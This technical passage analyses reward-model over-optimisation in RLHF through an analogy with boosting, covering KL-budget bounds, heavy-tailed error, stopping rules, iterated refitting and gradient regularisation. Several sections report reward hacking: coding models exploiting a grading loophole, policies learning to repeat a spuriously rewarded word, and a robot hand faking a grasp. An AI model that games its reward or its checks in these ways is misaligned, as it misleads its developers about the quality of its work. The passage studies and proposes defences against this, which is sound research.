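Once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), a larger budget does not raise this ceiling. If p is 0.01, that threshold is 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. When 2pM is much larger than 1, each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats. Nobody knows p for a real language model, so the formula gives how the budget should grow with data but not how large it should be.

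The theory also explains a plateau in gold reward better than a decline. The proxy it constructs is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so raising the proxy's average raises the average gold reward equally. This is not guaranteed for real reward models. The accompanying experiments fitted the height of the gold-reward peak but not the divergence at which it occurs, so they leave the budget rule largely untested.

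### A bound on the proxy's error

Boosting has a bound on overfitting that grows with total step size, and the proxy reward's error has a similar bound. Let u(y) be the proxy reward of answer y minus its gold reward, shifted by a constant so that its mean under the reference policy is zero. Suppose u is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning that for every number t, the mean of e^(t·u) under the reference policy is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Roughly, this means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

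The bound follows in four steps.

1. Consider the objective of the exact update with t·u as the reward, η = 1 and the reference policy as the starting point. As the previous section showed, this objective equals ln Z minus a KL divergence, so it is never more than ln Z. Here Z is the mean of e^(t·u) under the reference policy.
2. For any policy at a divergence of K nats, it follows that t × (mean of u) − K ≤ t²σ²/2.
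3. Dividing by a positive t gives: mean of u ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

mean of u ≤ σ√(2K).

Applying the same argument to −u gives a limit on how far the mean error can fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses this reasoning to bound the gain in gold reward.

With σ = 0.5 and K = 8, the mean error can shift by at most 2.0. If the proxy reward has risen by 3 points, the gold reward must have risen by at least 1. If the proxy has risen by only 1.5 points, the gold reward may have fallen by as much as 0.5.

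This bound closely resembles the one for boosting. When the variance of the proxy reward stays roughly constant, K is about half of s² times that variance, where s is the total step size. The bound is then σ × s × (standard deviation of the proxy reward). Like the term 2sR in Zhang and Yu's analysis, it is proportional to s and does not depend on the size of individual steps or the curvature of the objective. It therefore supports the early-stopping half of the analogy but not the shrinkage half.

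The constants are less alike. In boosting, R measures how well the base learners can fit labels assigned by coin flip, so a statistician can estimate it without the true labels, and it shrinks as the sample grows. In RLHF, σ depends on the gold reward of answers that may never have been judged. More comparisons reduce random error but don't remove mistakes that the annotators share.

σ can be larger than the standard deviation of the error. In the previous section's three-answer example, the proxy overrates C by 4 points and is right about A and B. C has a reference probability of only 1%, so the error's standard deviation is 0.40, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 1.3. At a total step size of 3, the policy is 1.3 nats from the reference and the mean error has risen by 1.25. The bound on this rise is 2.1 with σ = 1.3. Using the standard deviation instead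 would give 0.64, about half the actual rise. A sample of 50 reference answers would probably not include C, so the proxy would appear to have no error.

### Heavy-tailed error

An error u is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as it does under a power law. The mean of e^(t·u) is then infinite for every positive t, so the derivation above fails.

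Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, limiting the KL divergence does not bound the mean reward. However high the target and however small the KL limit, some policy has a mean reward above the target and a divergence below the limit.

Such a policy gives answers whose reward exceeds a high threshold x a total probability of c/x, for some constant c. Each of these answers scores at least x, so the mean reward rises by roughly c or more. If the reference policy exceeds x with probability P, the divergence is roughly (c/x)·ln(c/(xP)). Raising x increases the logarithm, but with a heavy tail the factor 1/x shrinks faster, so the divergence falls.

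For example, suppose the probability that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, and let c = 2.

| Threshold | Reference probability of exceeding it | New probability | Rise in mean error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 2% | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.2% | 3.0 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.02% | 3.0 | 0.0036 |

With sub-Gaussian error and σ = 0.5, the same rise would require at least 18 nats. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its mean barely changes at such small divergences. The proxy reward can then be very large while the answers are no better than before, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

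A KL budget therefore gives no guarantee against heavy-tailed error, but training may not find these policies. A batch of 512 answers would almost never include one whose probability is one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a KL penalty is more likely to let the divergence grow than to shrink it towards zero.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found little to exploit. A policy that produced the best such sequence 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the original model and would gain less than 0.03 points. These tests measured the reward rather than its error, because measuring the error would have required a gold standard. A light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely but doesn't exclude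 it.

Light tails alone do not prevent over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that the gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if three conditions hold: the gold reward and the error are both light-tailed, they are independent of each other, and the gold reward has no maximum. Gao and colleagues observed a decline instead, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this is because the error is not independent and overrated answers tend to be bad. This is true of the three-answer example, where the error is never more than 4 points but only the worst answer has any error.

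### What the policy learns first

Early stopping works in boosting when the base learner fits real structure before noise. For early stopping to work in RLHF, answers that are really better would have to gain probability before answers that the reward model only overrates.

In the three-answer example, B starts out 39 times as probable as C, and C's proxy reward is 1 point higher. Under the exact update, C overtakes B when e^s reaches 39, at a total step size s of about 3.7. An overrated answer takes over later if it starts out rarer or has a smaller lead in proxy reward. If A, B and C instead had reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the covariance between proxy and gold reward would be −0.43 at the start. The gold reward would then fall from the first update, so early stopping would have no gain to preserve.

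One reason to expect the favourable order is that the comparisons often involve answers from the reference policy or a similar model. Fitting the reward model to this data can therefore correct mistakes about common answers, while mistakes about rare ones remain. This reasoning does not cover biases shared by the people making the comparisons, such as a liking for flattery, which can affect common answers too.

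The experimental evidence is mixed. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose at first, but the proxy reward rose faster, so part of even the early proxy gain was error. Rafailov and colleagues found that, during DPO training, an answer's length better predicted the change in its log-probability in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. They hypothesise that a model relies more on simple features when its capacity or KL budget is limited. Longer summaries may sometimes be better, but this finding suggests that a small KL budget does not ensure genuine improvement.

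In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small simulated environments such as grids and random networks of states. They drew the true rewards at random and constructed proxies at varying distances from them. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. In the others, the most heavily optimised policy did as well as any before it, so stopping early would not have helped.

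The order can also depend on details of training that have nothing to do with the reward. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) analysed 325 training runs on programming tasks with a loophole in the automatic grading. The reward was not learned, but its flaw was known exactly, so they could count how often the model exploited it. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole.

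A model that exploited the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset earlier. From the same starting model, the onset varied with the order of the prompts, the number of attempts per prompt and the learning rate, and even between runs with identical settings. Moving from easy prompts to hard ones made the problem worse. Using a simulator, Deng and colleagues found a prompt order that let training run 96.6% longer before the onset.

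A fixed number of updates is therefore an unreliable stopping rule even for a familiar task. When Deng and colleagues used five complete runs to predict the median onset in five more runs with the same settings, the prediction was off by 24% on average.

### Rules for deciding when to stop

| Rule | Stop when | What developers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels | judgements of the current answers get worse | people's opinion of new answers at each checkpoint |
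| KL budget | the divergence reaches a limit | where the gold reward peaks, or the scale of the proxy's error |
| Proxy threshold | the mean proxy reward reaches a limit | the score above which the reward model is unreliable |
| Geometric rule | movement earns too little proxy reward | a bound on the angle between the proxy and gold rewards |

In boosting, the same held-out labels can be used throughout training because the correct label for an input does not depend on the predictor. In RLHF, the policy writes different answers at each checkpoint, so developers cannot reuse earlier judgements. They would need about 2,200 new judgements per checkpoint, or 22,000 for ten, to detect a fall in the win rate from 60% to 57% at two standard errors.

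A language model can replace the human judges at much lower cost. It is also a proxy, but choosing among ten checkpoints exploits its errors far less than training against it would. If its errors at the ten checkpoints are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The greater danger is a bias it shares with the reward model, because its scores would then keep rising along with the reward model's.

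*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping after two consecutive falls in a held-out evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. The paper tests this rule on a simulated computing platform where 60% of RLHF runs over-optimised and the rest kept improving. The rule caught 99% of the over-optimising runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the over-optimising runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both kinds of run. Stopping every run at a fixed point wrongly ended 65% of the healthy ones. The simulation used artificial curves with a clear peak and little noise, so results on real runs would probably be worse.

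Some researchers try to detect over-optimisation from the answers themselves. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used such a detector to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. With a standard reward model, this led to a higher win rate than a KL penalty did. But identifying when over-optimisation began is harder than noticing it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared detectors on six runs whose reward came from written scoring criteria. A specialised system came closest to the true onset. General-purpose AI agents often recognised the hacking but placed its start too early, because of superficial signs, or too late, after the shortcut had already become dominant.

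**A KL budget** stops training when the policy's divergence from the initial model reaches a set limit. Developers can estimate the divergence from the probabilities that the two models give to the sampled answers, with no new labels. Choosing the limit is harder. Developers can calculate it from Gao's formula only after someone has measured the gold reward in comparable runs, or from the error bound only if σ is known. Divergence is also an imperfect measure of risk. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase it without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

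**Stopping at a proxy-reward threshold** requires the least extra computation, because training computes the proxy reward anyway. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge. In the standard run and three variants with rescaled or clipped rewards, the win rate began to fall once the proxy reward reached about 6. The standard run's best checkpoint won 70.5% of length-adjusted comparisons with the starting model, but its final checkpoint won 0.1%.

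A threshold of 6 is meaningful only for that reward model, because adding a constant to every score would shift it. Fu and colleagues also converted the scores into the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer beats one from the reference model. This probability matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and became unreliable above that. The conversion removes the arbitrary constant, but they still needed the judge to find the limit.

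Using this probability as the training reward reduces the incentive to keep raising the score. An extra point of proxy reward adds about 0.25 to the training reward when the probability is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. The final model trained this way won 70.8% of comparisons, but across all nine methods that Fu and colleagues compared, the best checkpoint from each won between 69% and 72%. Reshaping the reward gave developers more time to stop training but did not raise the peak win rate. A stronger KL penalty also reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate. The collapse may be partly specific to PPO, because it did not occur with GRPO, which lacks PPO's second network for predicting future reward.

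Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional space. The expected reward is a weighted sum of them, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, and the policy's next move makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. The angle between the move and the true reward's direction is then at most φ + θ. The move is certain to increase the true reward if this sum is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ is greater than sin θ.

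Developers can calculate cos φ without knowing the true reward, by dividing the proxy reward gained per unit of distance by the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30 degrees, training may continue as long as this ratio is above 0.5. At first the policy can move almost directly towards higher proxy reward. Later it reaches limits, because no probability can fall below zero, and moving along them widens the angle φ. At 50 degrees the ratio is 0.64 and training continues, but at 70 degrees it is 0.34 and training stops because the true reward might be falling.

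This rule prevented any fall from an earlier peak in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as further training would lower the score on any reward function within the angle θ, even if it would raise the score on most of them. The guarantee no longer holds if θ is set too low.

Language models also have so many possible answers that developers could only approximate the frequencies. Another problem is that the angle ignores how likely the reference policy is to give each answer. In the three-answer example, the two rewards disagree so strongly about C that the angle between them is about 131 degrees. With a θ that large, no move is safe in the worst case, so training could not begin, even though stopping at the right moment would have raised the mean gold reward from 0.37 to 0.54.

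## Residuals, fresh labels and refitting the reward model

Early stopping limits how far the policy can exploit a reward model's errors but doesn't correct them. Boosting can also correct its own mistakes, because each round compares the predictor with the labels again. RLHF also takes repeated steps (premise 3), but they include no such comparison unless developers collect new judgements and refit the reward model.

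### Residuals and a frozen reward model

Later trees can correct an earlier tree's error because they fit the residual it leaves. In the three-point example from the first section, the first tree lowered the prediction for x = 2 from 40 to 32, below its label of 36. The second tree fitted the resulting residual of +4 and raised the prediction to 37.

Every exact policy update, by contrast, uses the same proxy reward. In the three-answer example, the mean gold reward falls from 0.37 to −0.74 by the time the total step size reaches 4, as answer C becomes more common. C's proxy reward is still 2, and the mean proxy reward has risen throughout, so nothing measured during training would reveal the reward model's error.

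Boosting also treats its labels as correct. If someone had typed 63 instead of 36 for x = 2, the trees would fit 63 and the training loss would fall as usual. But typing errors are mostly independent of each other, so they tend to cancel in trees that average over many examples. A reward model's errors are less likely to cancel, because similar answers probably get similar wrong scores.

### Answers the reward model has not seen

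A boosted predictor receives new inputs from the same population as its training sample, and its predictions do not change that population. In RLHF, the policy produces the answers that the reward model scores, and as the policy improves, its answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a result of this distribution shift, and argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data.

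A simple case shows how that can happen. Let x be the length of an answer, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and assume x is normally distributed. The gold reward is 2x − x²/2, so longer answers are better up to x = 2 and worse beyond it. The reward model can only represent a straight line. The line that best fits unlimited exact judgements of answers with average length m has a slope of 2 − m. For answers from the reference policy, m is 0 and the slope is 2, so the reward model favours longer answers without limit.

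An exact update with total step size s raises the average length by s times the slope. The table compares a frozen reward model with one refit on the current policy's answers each time the total step size grows by 0.5.

| Total step size | Average length, frozen | Gain in gold reward, frozen | Average length, refitted | Gain in gold reward, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
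| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.5 | 1.88 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.88 | 1.99 |

The frozen model leads to over-optimisation even without noise or a shortage of labels. With refitting, the slope shrinks as the policy approaches the best length, so the policy settles there.

If h is the total step size between refits, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the best length by 1 − h. Linear boosting has the same form, since each round leaves a fraction 1 − νμ of a pattern's residual. Refitting therefore gives RLHF something like a residual for shrinkage to act on. With h = 0.5, the distance halves each round. With h = 2.5, the policy overshoots and ends 1.5 times as far from the best length, on the other side. Only the total movement between refits matters here, so dividing that movement into smaller exact updates doesn't change the result.

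New labels are expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* reweights the existing comparisons to give more weight to answers that the current policy favours. The paper reports a more accurate reward model on the current policy's answers and a higher final reward, with no additional data. But reweighting cannot add answers that nobody sampled, and it becomes less effective as the policy changes. In the length example, 10,000 judgements of reference answers have an effective sample size of about 3,700 once the average length has reached 1, and about 180 once it has reached 2.

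### Overfitting in the reward model

Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, as the first section noted, so the boosting remedy applies there literally.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, supports the early-stopping half of the remedy. Training for several epochs (passes over the data) quickly overfitted the reward model and clearly worsened its loss on held-out comparisons, so the final version was trained for one. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but that range is narrow compared with the factor of 33 in Friedman's simulation, so the result provides little evidence about much smaller steps.

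Later work gives no single best number of epochs. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) trained small add-on weights for two epochs because the held-out loss levelled off during the second. It used only one epoch when training all the weights, which carries a greater risk of overfitting. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes one epoch as common practice but cites several recent successes with two or more. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) usually stopped after one or two epochs but saw no significant fall in held-out accuracy after five.

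Part of the disagreement may come from what each measured. The Bradley-Terry loss on a comparison is 1.3 if the reward model scores the wrong answer 1 point higher than the right one, and 5.0 if it scores it 5 points higher. Both errors count as one mistake in the accuracy figure, so a model can become badly overconfident without losing accuracy. The policy responds to the size of the scores, so the loss is probably the safer guide to when to stop.

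More labels help a reward model in a way that more passes over the same labels do not. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. To check whether the models had taken too few gradient steps, they trained for four epochs instead of one, and the gold reward after optimisation did not change. One epoch on four times as much data raised it substantially. The models lacked information about people's preferences, and repeating old comparisons could not supply it.

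This shortage is hard to avoid because policy training uses far more episodes than there are labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used at most 60,000 labelled samples to train its reward model, but 2 million episodes to train its policy. Its attempts to train both in one shared network failed because maintaining the reward model's performance would have required many epochs on the same labels, which would have led to overfitting.

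*Iterative Data Smoothing* moves the labels towards the reward model's own predictions during training, which keeps the scores of rarely compared answers moderate. Boosting does the reverse, since each new tree fits the current predictor's residuals.

**Regularisation** means adding a term to the training loss that discourages certain solutions. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tested a term that keeps the average score in each training batch near zero. An answer's score is the product of a weight vector and the network's internal representation of the answer. Bradley-Terry training can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The weight vector's length stayed near 1, so the gap grew largely because the representations moved further apart. Hong and colleagues attribute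 poor performance on unseen data to the resulting spread in the representations' lengths.

They trained reward models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on 51,200 examples, using another reward model as the gold standard. Their four test sets combined familiar or new prompts with answers from familiar or new language models. With ordinary training, the agreement between the reward model's rankings and the gold rankings (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings) was 0.705 on new prompts with answers from familiar models. It fell to 0.587 when the answers also came from new models. Policy training produces this kind of shift in the source of the answers, and a test that holds out only prompts would not detect it.

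The added term improved agreement on all four test sets. During reinforcement learning, the gold reward stalled in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the regularised one. In a larger experiment, using the regularised reward model made answers 40% shorter and raised the win rate on a standard benchmark by 7%. On a separate test of reward models, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard comparisons but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones, so overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

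Why the term works is less clear. Hong and colleagues say it restrains extreme scores, but a batch with scores of +10 and −10 averages zero, so the term does not penalise it. The benefit also does not appear everywhere. *BaseReward* (2025) tried a similar term on reward models for images and text, and left it out of its default recipe.

*reWordBench* (2025) used a different regulariser, which encourages the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This made the model more robust to altered inputs and improved the answers selected with it. The benefit did not extend to questions about safety, presumably because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. Regularisation can make better use of the available labels, but it cannot replace preference labels that were never collected.

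### The predicted gain from refitting

In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, refit the reward model, train the policy against it, and repeat. Gao and colleagues used their formula for the gold reward, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), to estimate the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, where distance is the square root of the KL divergence. One round then earns

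(d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)).

Since ln(d/k) = ln d − ln k, all k rounds together earn

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

A single round over the whole distance earns d(α − β ln d), so refitting adds

β·d·ln k.

With β = 0.1, d = 4 and k = 4, the gain is 0.1 × 4 × 1.386, or about 0.55 standard deviations of the initial policy's gold reward. Doubling the number of rounds adds another 0.28 each time. The formula gives no improvement in the part of the shortfall that α captures. Gao and colleagues attribute that part to noise that makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy.

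The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Distances add if every round moves the policy in the same direction. If refitting turns the policy in unrelated directions, four rounds of distance 1 leave it about 2 from the start, not 4. The formula must also fail for large k, because it implies that the gain grows without limit as rounds get shorter. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance and left the assumptions for others to test.

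If each round could continue until its own peak, k rounds would produce k times the peak gain of one round, so forty rounds would produce forty times the gain. Experiments can check this.

The theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cannot settle this question because its limit on the gain from M comparisons assumes that developers choose the pairs without any information about the rewards. In iterated RLHF, earlier judgements shape the policy that produces the next pairs. The paper leaves such adaptive collection to future work.

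### Experiments with refitting

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, fitted a new proxy for five epochs and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

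Refitting the reward model helped. Beyond about 200 nats, first-round policies had negative gold scores, while the fourth-round policies in the comparison of data strategies still had positive ones. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. But improvements began to level off after three rounds, far from the proportional growth that Gao's assumptions imply, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration.

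Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. By the fourth round that meant four times as much data, so some of the benefit may have come from quantity alone. Quantity cannot explain all of it, because reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Fresh comparisons therefore seem to help partly because they concern the answers the policy now gives. Comparing four rounds of labels with the same number collected all at once on the initial policy's answers would separate the two effects more cleanly.

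Combining the reward models helped less than pooling the data. With the small proxies, averaging the scores or the weights of successive models did about as well as using only the latest model. With the larger proxies, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling all the data.

The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Boosting always continues from the current predictor, and Gao's derivation likewise assumes that each round continues from the last policy. When Wolf and colleagues tried this, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting every round from the initial policy was the most reliable option. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement, but did not catch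 up with restarting within four rounds.

The most successful version of iterated RLHF therefore resembles boosting only in part. The reward model accumulates corrections from round to round, but each round discards the policy's earlier training. This avoids having to repair an over-optimised policy, but it also means that these runs do not directly test Gao's formula, which adds up the distances of successive rounds.

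Wolf and colleagues suggest that prolonged training had made the policy's answers too uniform to improve further. They also cite a theorem that repeated refitting converges to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. They note that PPO generally does not satisfy this condition. Keeping h below 2 has the same purpose in the length example.

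*Fake it till You Make it* (2025) found a similar levelling-off in image generation. Its reward model improved each time it learned from the latest generator's images, until the gains became marginal after several rounds.

Refitting can also go wrong in ways that restarting would not fix. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that a policy influences its future reward model through the answers it supplies as training data, and that ordinary training ignores this influence. In one simulation, an answer was a point in ten-dimensional space and the gold reward had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network, and developers' judgements were exact. Each of the 4,000 iterations added five new answers, and the reward model trained on the 50 most recent. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted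 away from it. Such failures were especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the gold reward, and a larger network could improve the outcome substantially.

Their remedy adds a correction to the proxy reward. In its simplest form, the correction is proportional to

−(proxy reward − gold reward),

multiplied by a measure of how strongly a training step on that answer would change its score. This is close to a residual in boosting, because it pushes the policy away from answers the reward model overrates and towards those it underrates.

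Gauthier and colleagues tested the idea on a 1-billion-parameter language model, using a frozen model of the same size to simulate people's preferences. At each of 500 iterations, the policy generated eight answers and learned from the one with the highest corrected score. A separate judge compared the resulting models on 817 questions. The corrected version won 440 comparisons with ordinary iterated RLHF, lost 256 and tied 121.

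That version uses the simulated preferences to choose each answer, and such information is scarce in practice. A more practical version estimates the error from how much the reward model's predictions changed at its last update. It won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, a much smaller advantage. The correction helped, but these comparisons do not show that ordinary refitting had made the model worse than it was at the start.

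### Errors that survive refitting

Boosting calculates a residual for every training example, however poor the current prediction, but iterated RLHF collects judgements only on answers that the policy produces. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that if the policy gives the best answer a small probability, ordinary sampling may never find it. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 pairs of answers to the prompt have only an 18% chance of including it. If the reward model underrates the answer, training makes it rarer still, which can keep the error from being corrected. Overrated answers are easier to catch because training makes them more common. In the three-answer example, about 20 of 1,000 random pairs from the reference policy would compare C with another answer, and about 230 would at a total step size of 2.

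Even many comparisons may not reveal why people prefer an answer. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately built a model whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant word. The judge preferred those answers for their quality, but the reward model learned to reward the word as well. After PPO, nearly every answer contained it. When the judge compared answers with similar content, though, it preferred the one without the word 79% of the time.

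In ordinary prediction, relying on such a word might do no harm, because its link with quality would also hold for new examples. Policy training breaks that link because the policy learns to use the word whether or not the answer is good. Fresh comparisons help only if some pairs contain a good answer without the word, because once every answer contains it, comparisons can't show whether people want it. Hahm and colleagues found that existing remedies, including iterated RLHF, could not fully remove such biases without lowering answer quality.

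Errors that labellers share are the hardest to correct, because a consistent preference for the wrong thing does not average out. Random disagreement is less of a problem. In one version of the experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, about a third of the labels differed from the gold ranking, and the gold reward still grew with the number of comparisons in nearly the predicted way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated labels leave out shared errors as a source of over-optimisation, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues also leave them out, because the model that labels the answers also defines what counts as good.

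In the length example, suppose that labellers add one point for each extra standard deviation of length. Their judgements follow 3x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 3 instead of x = 2. Refitting after every 0.5 of total step size raises the average length to 1.5, 2.25 and then 2.63, approaching 3. The gain in gold reward peaks at 1.97 in the second round, then declines towards 1.5. If the same labellers made new judgements, they would rate each policy above the one before.

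## Learning rate, flatness and the policy that training reaches

With a fixed reward model, step size does not change the path of the exact policy update, which adjusts each answer's probability separately. A neural network cannot adjust answers separately because they all depend on the same parameters. Many parameter settings can earn nearly the same proxy reward. Just as step size in tree boosting changes which trees later rounds choose, it could change which of these settings a neural policy reaches. Research on neural networks suggests that it does, but with plain gradient descent, larger steps tend to reach better solutions.

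### Finite steps as a hidden penalty

With infinitely small steps, gradient descent would follow a smooth path called gradient flow, always moving in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Real steps leave that path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that steps of size h stay closer to the gradient flow of a slightly different loss,

E + (h/4)·‖∇E‖²,

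where E is the original loss and ‖∇E‖² is the sum of its squared slopes. The derivation compares one step with gradient flow over a time h.

1. Gradient flow moves the parameters by about −h∇E + (h²/2)H∇E, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The second term appears because the slope changes along the way.
2. A gradient-descent step moves them by −h∇E.
3. The flow would match the step if it had an extra velocity of −(h/2)H∇E to cancel that second term.
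4. H∇E is half the gradient of ‖∇E‖², so the extra velocity is exactly what a penalty of (h/4)‖∇E‖² would produce.

For example, suppose the loss is ½θ², θ starts at 1 and the step size is 0.2. One step of gradient descent moves θ to 0.800. Over a time of 0.2, gradient flow moves it to 0.819 on the original loss and 0.803 on the modified loss.

Here curvature can change which solution training reaches, whereas in Zhang and Yu's theorem it only made progress less efficient. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model with two parameters, a and b. In a simple version, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², so every point with ab = 1 is a perfect fit. The greatest curvature at such a point is a² + b². Each step with learning rate h multiplies a² − b² by 1 − h²(ab − 1)², so larger steps bring the two parameters closer in size. Starting from a = 3 and b = 1, training ends as follows.

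| Step size | Final a | Final b | Curvature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit as h → 0 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 8.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 8.23 |
| 0.1 | 2.79 | 0.36 | 7.94 |
| 0.2 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 6.35 |

Larger steps lead to a flatter minimum, one where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. In this model all the minima give the same predictions, so flatness has no practical value. But in a large network, two minima that fit the training data perfectly can give different predictions for new inputs.

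Barrett and Dherin trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher accuracy on new images. Friedman found the reverse for trees. To test whether the penalty itself could help, Barrett and Dherin added it explicitly while training a larger network on photographs, and test accuracy rose by more than 12%.

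The theory doesn't cover very large steps, which make training unstable, and its derivation assumes that every step uses all the data. The penalty is zero at any minimum because the gradient is zero there, so it affects the route to a minimum but cannot move training out of a poor one.

### From a small gradient to an accurate reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added an explicit penalty of this kind to policy training. If J is the expected proxy reward and w is the penalty's weight, training maximises

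J − w·‖∇J‖².

They argue that this keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and the argument has three steps.

First, penalising the gradient steers training towards flat maxima of the proxy reward, where small changes to the parameters reduce the reward only slightly. This idea is familiar from supervised learning.

Second, a policy at a flat maximum rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy rewards. To prove this, Ackermann and colleagues treat an answer as a point in continuous space and assume that the policy adds normal noise to an average answer. They also assume that the proxy reward is smooth, so its slope changes by at most b per unit of distance. Suppose that moving the average answer by up to D lowers the expected proxy reward by at most ℓ. The slope of the proxy at the average answer is then at most

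G = ℓ/D + bD/2 + b × (average size of the noise).

A pair of answers is sharp if they lie within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward. When K/δ exceeds G, at least one answer in a sharp pair must lie further than (K/δ − G)/b from the average. In one dimension, with standard normal noise, b = 0.2, D = 1 and K = δ = 0.5, the proof shows that at most 0.3% of pairs are sharp if ℓ is 0.1, and at most 46% if ℓ is 0.5.

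Third, sharp pairs reveal mistakes in the reward model. This step assumes that the gold reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two answers within δ of each other then differ by at most Lδ in gold reward. If the proxy puts them further apart than K, and K is greater than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about them. Its Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

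2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × (share of sharp pairs),

where σ(x) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a lead of x. With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and 10% of pairs sharp, the excess is at least 0.022. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69, for comparison.

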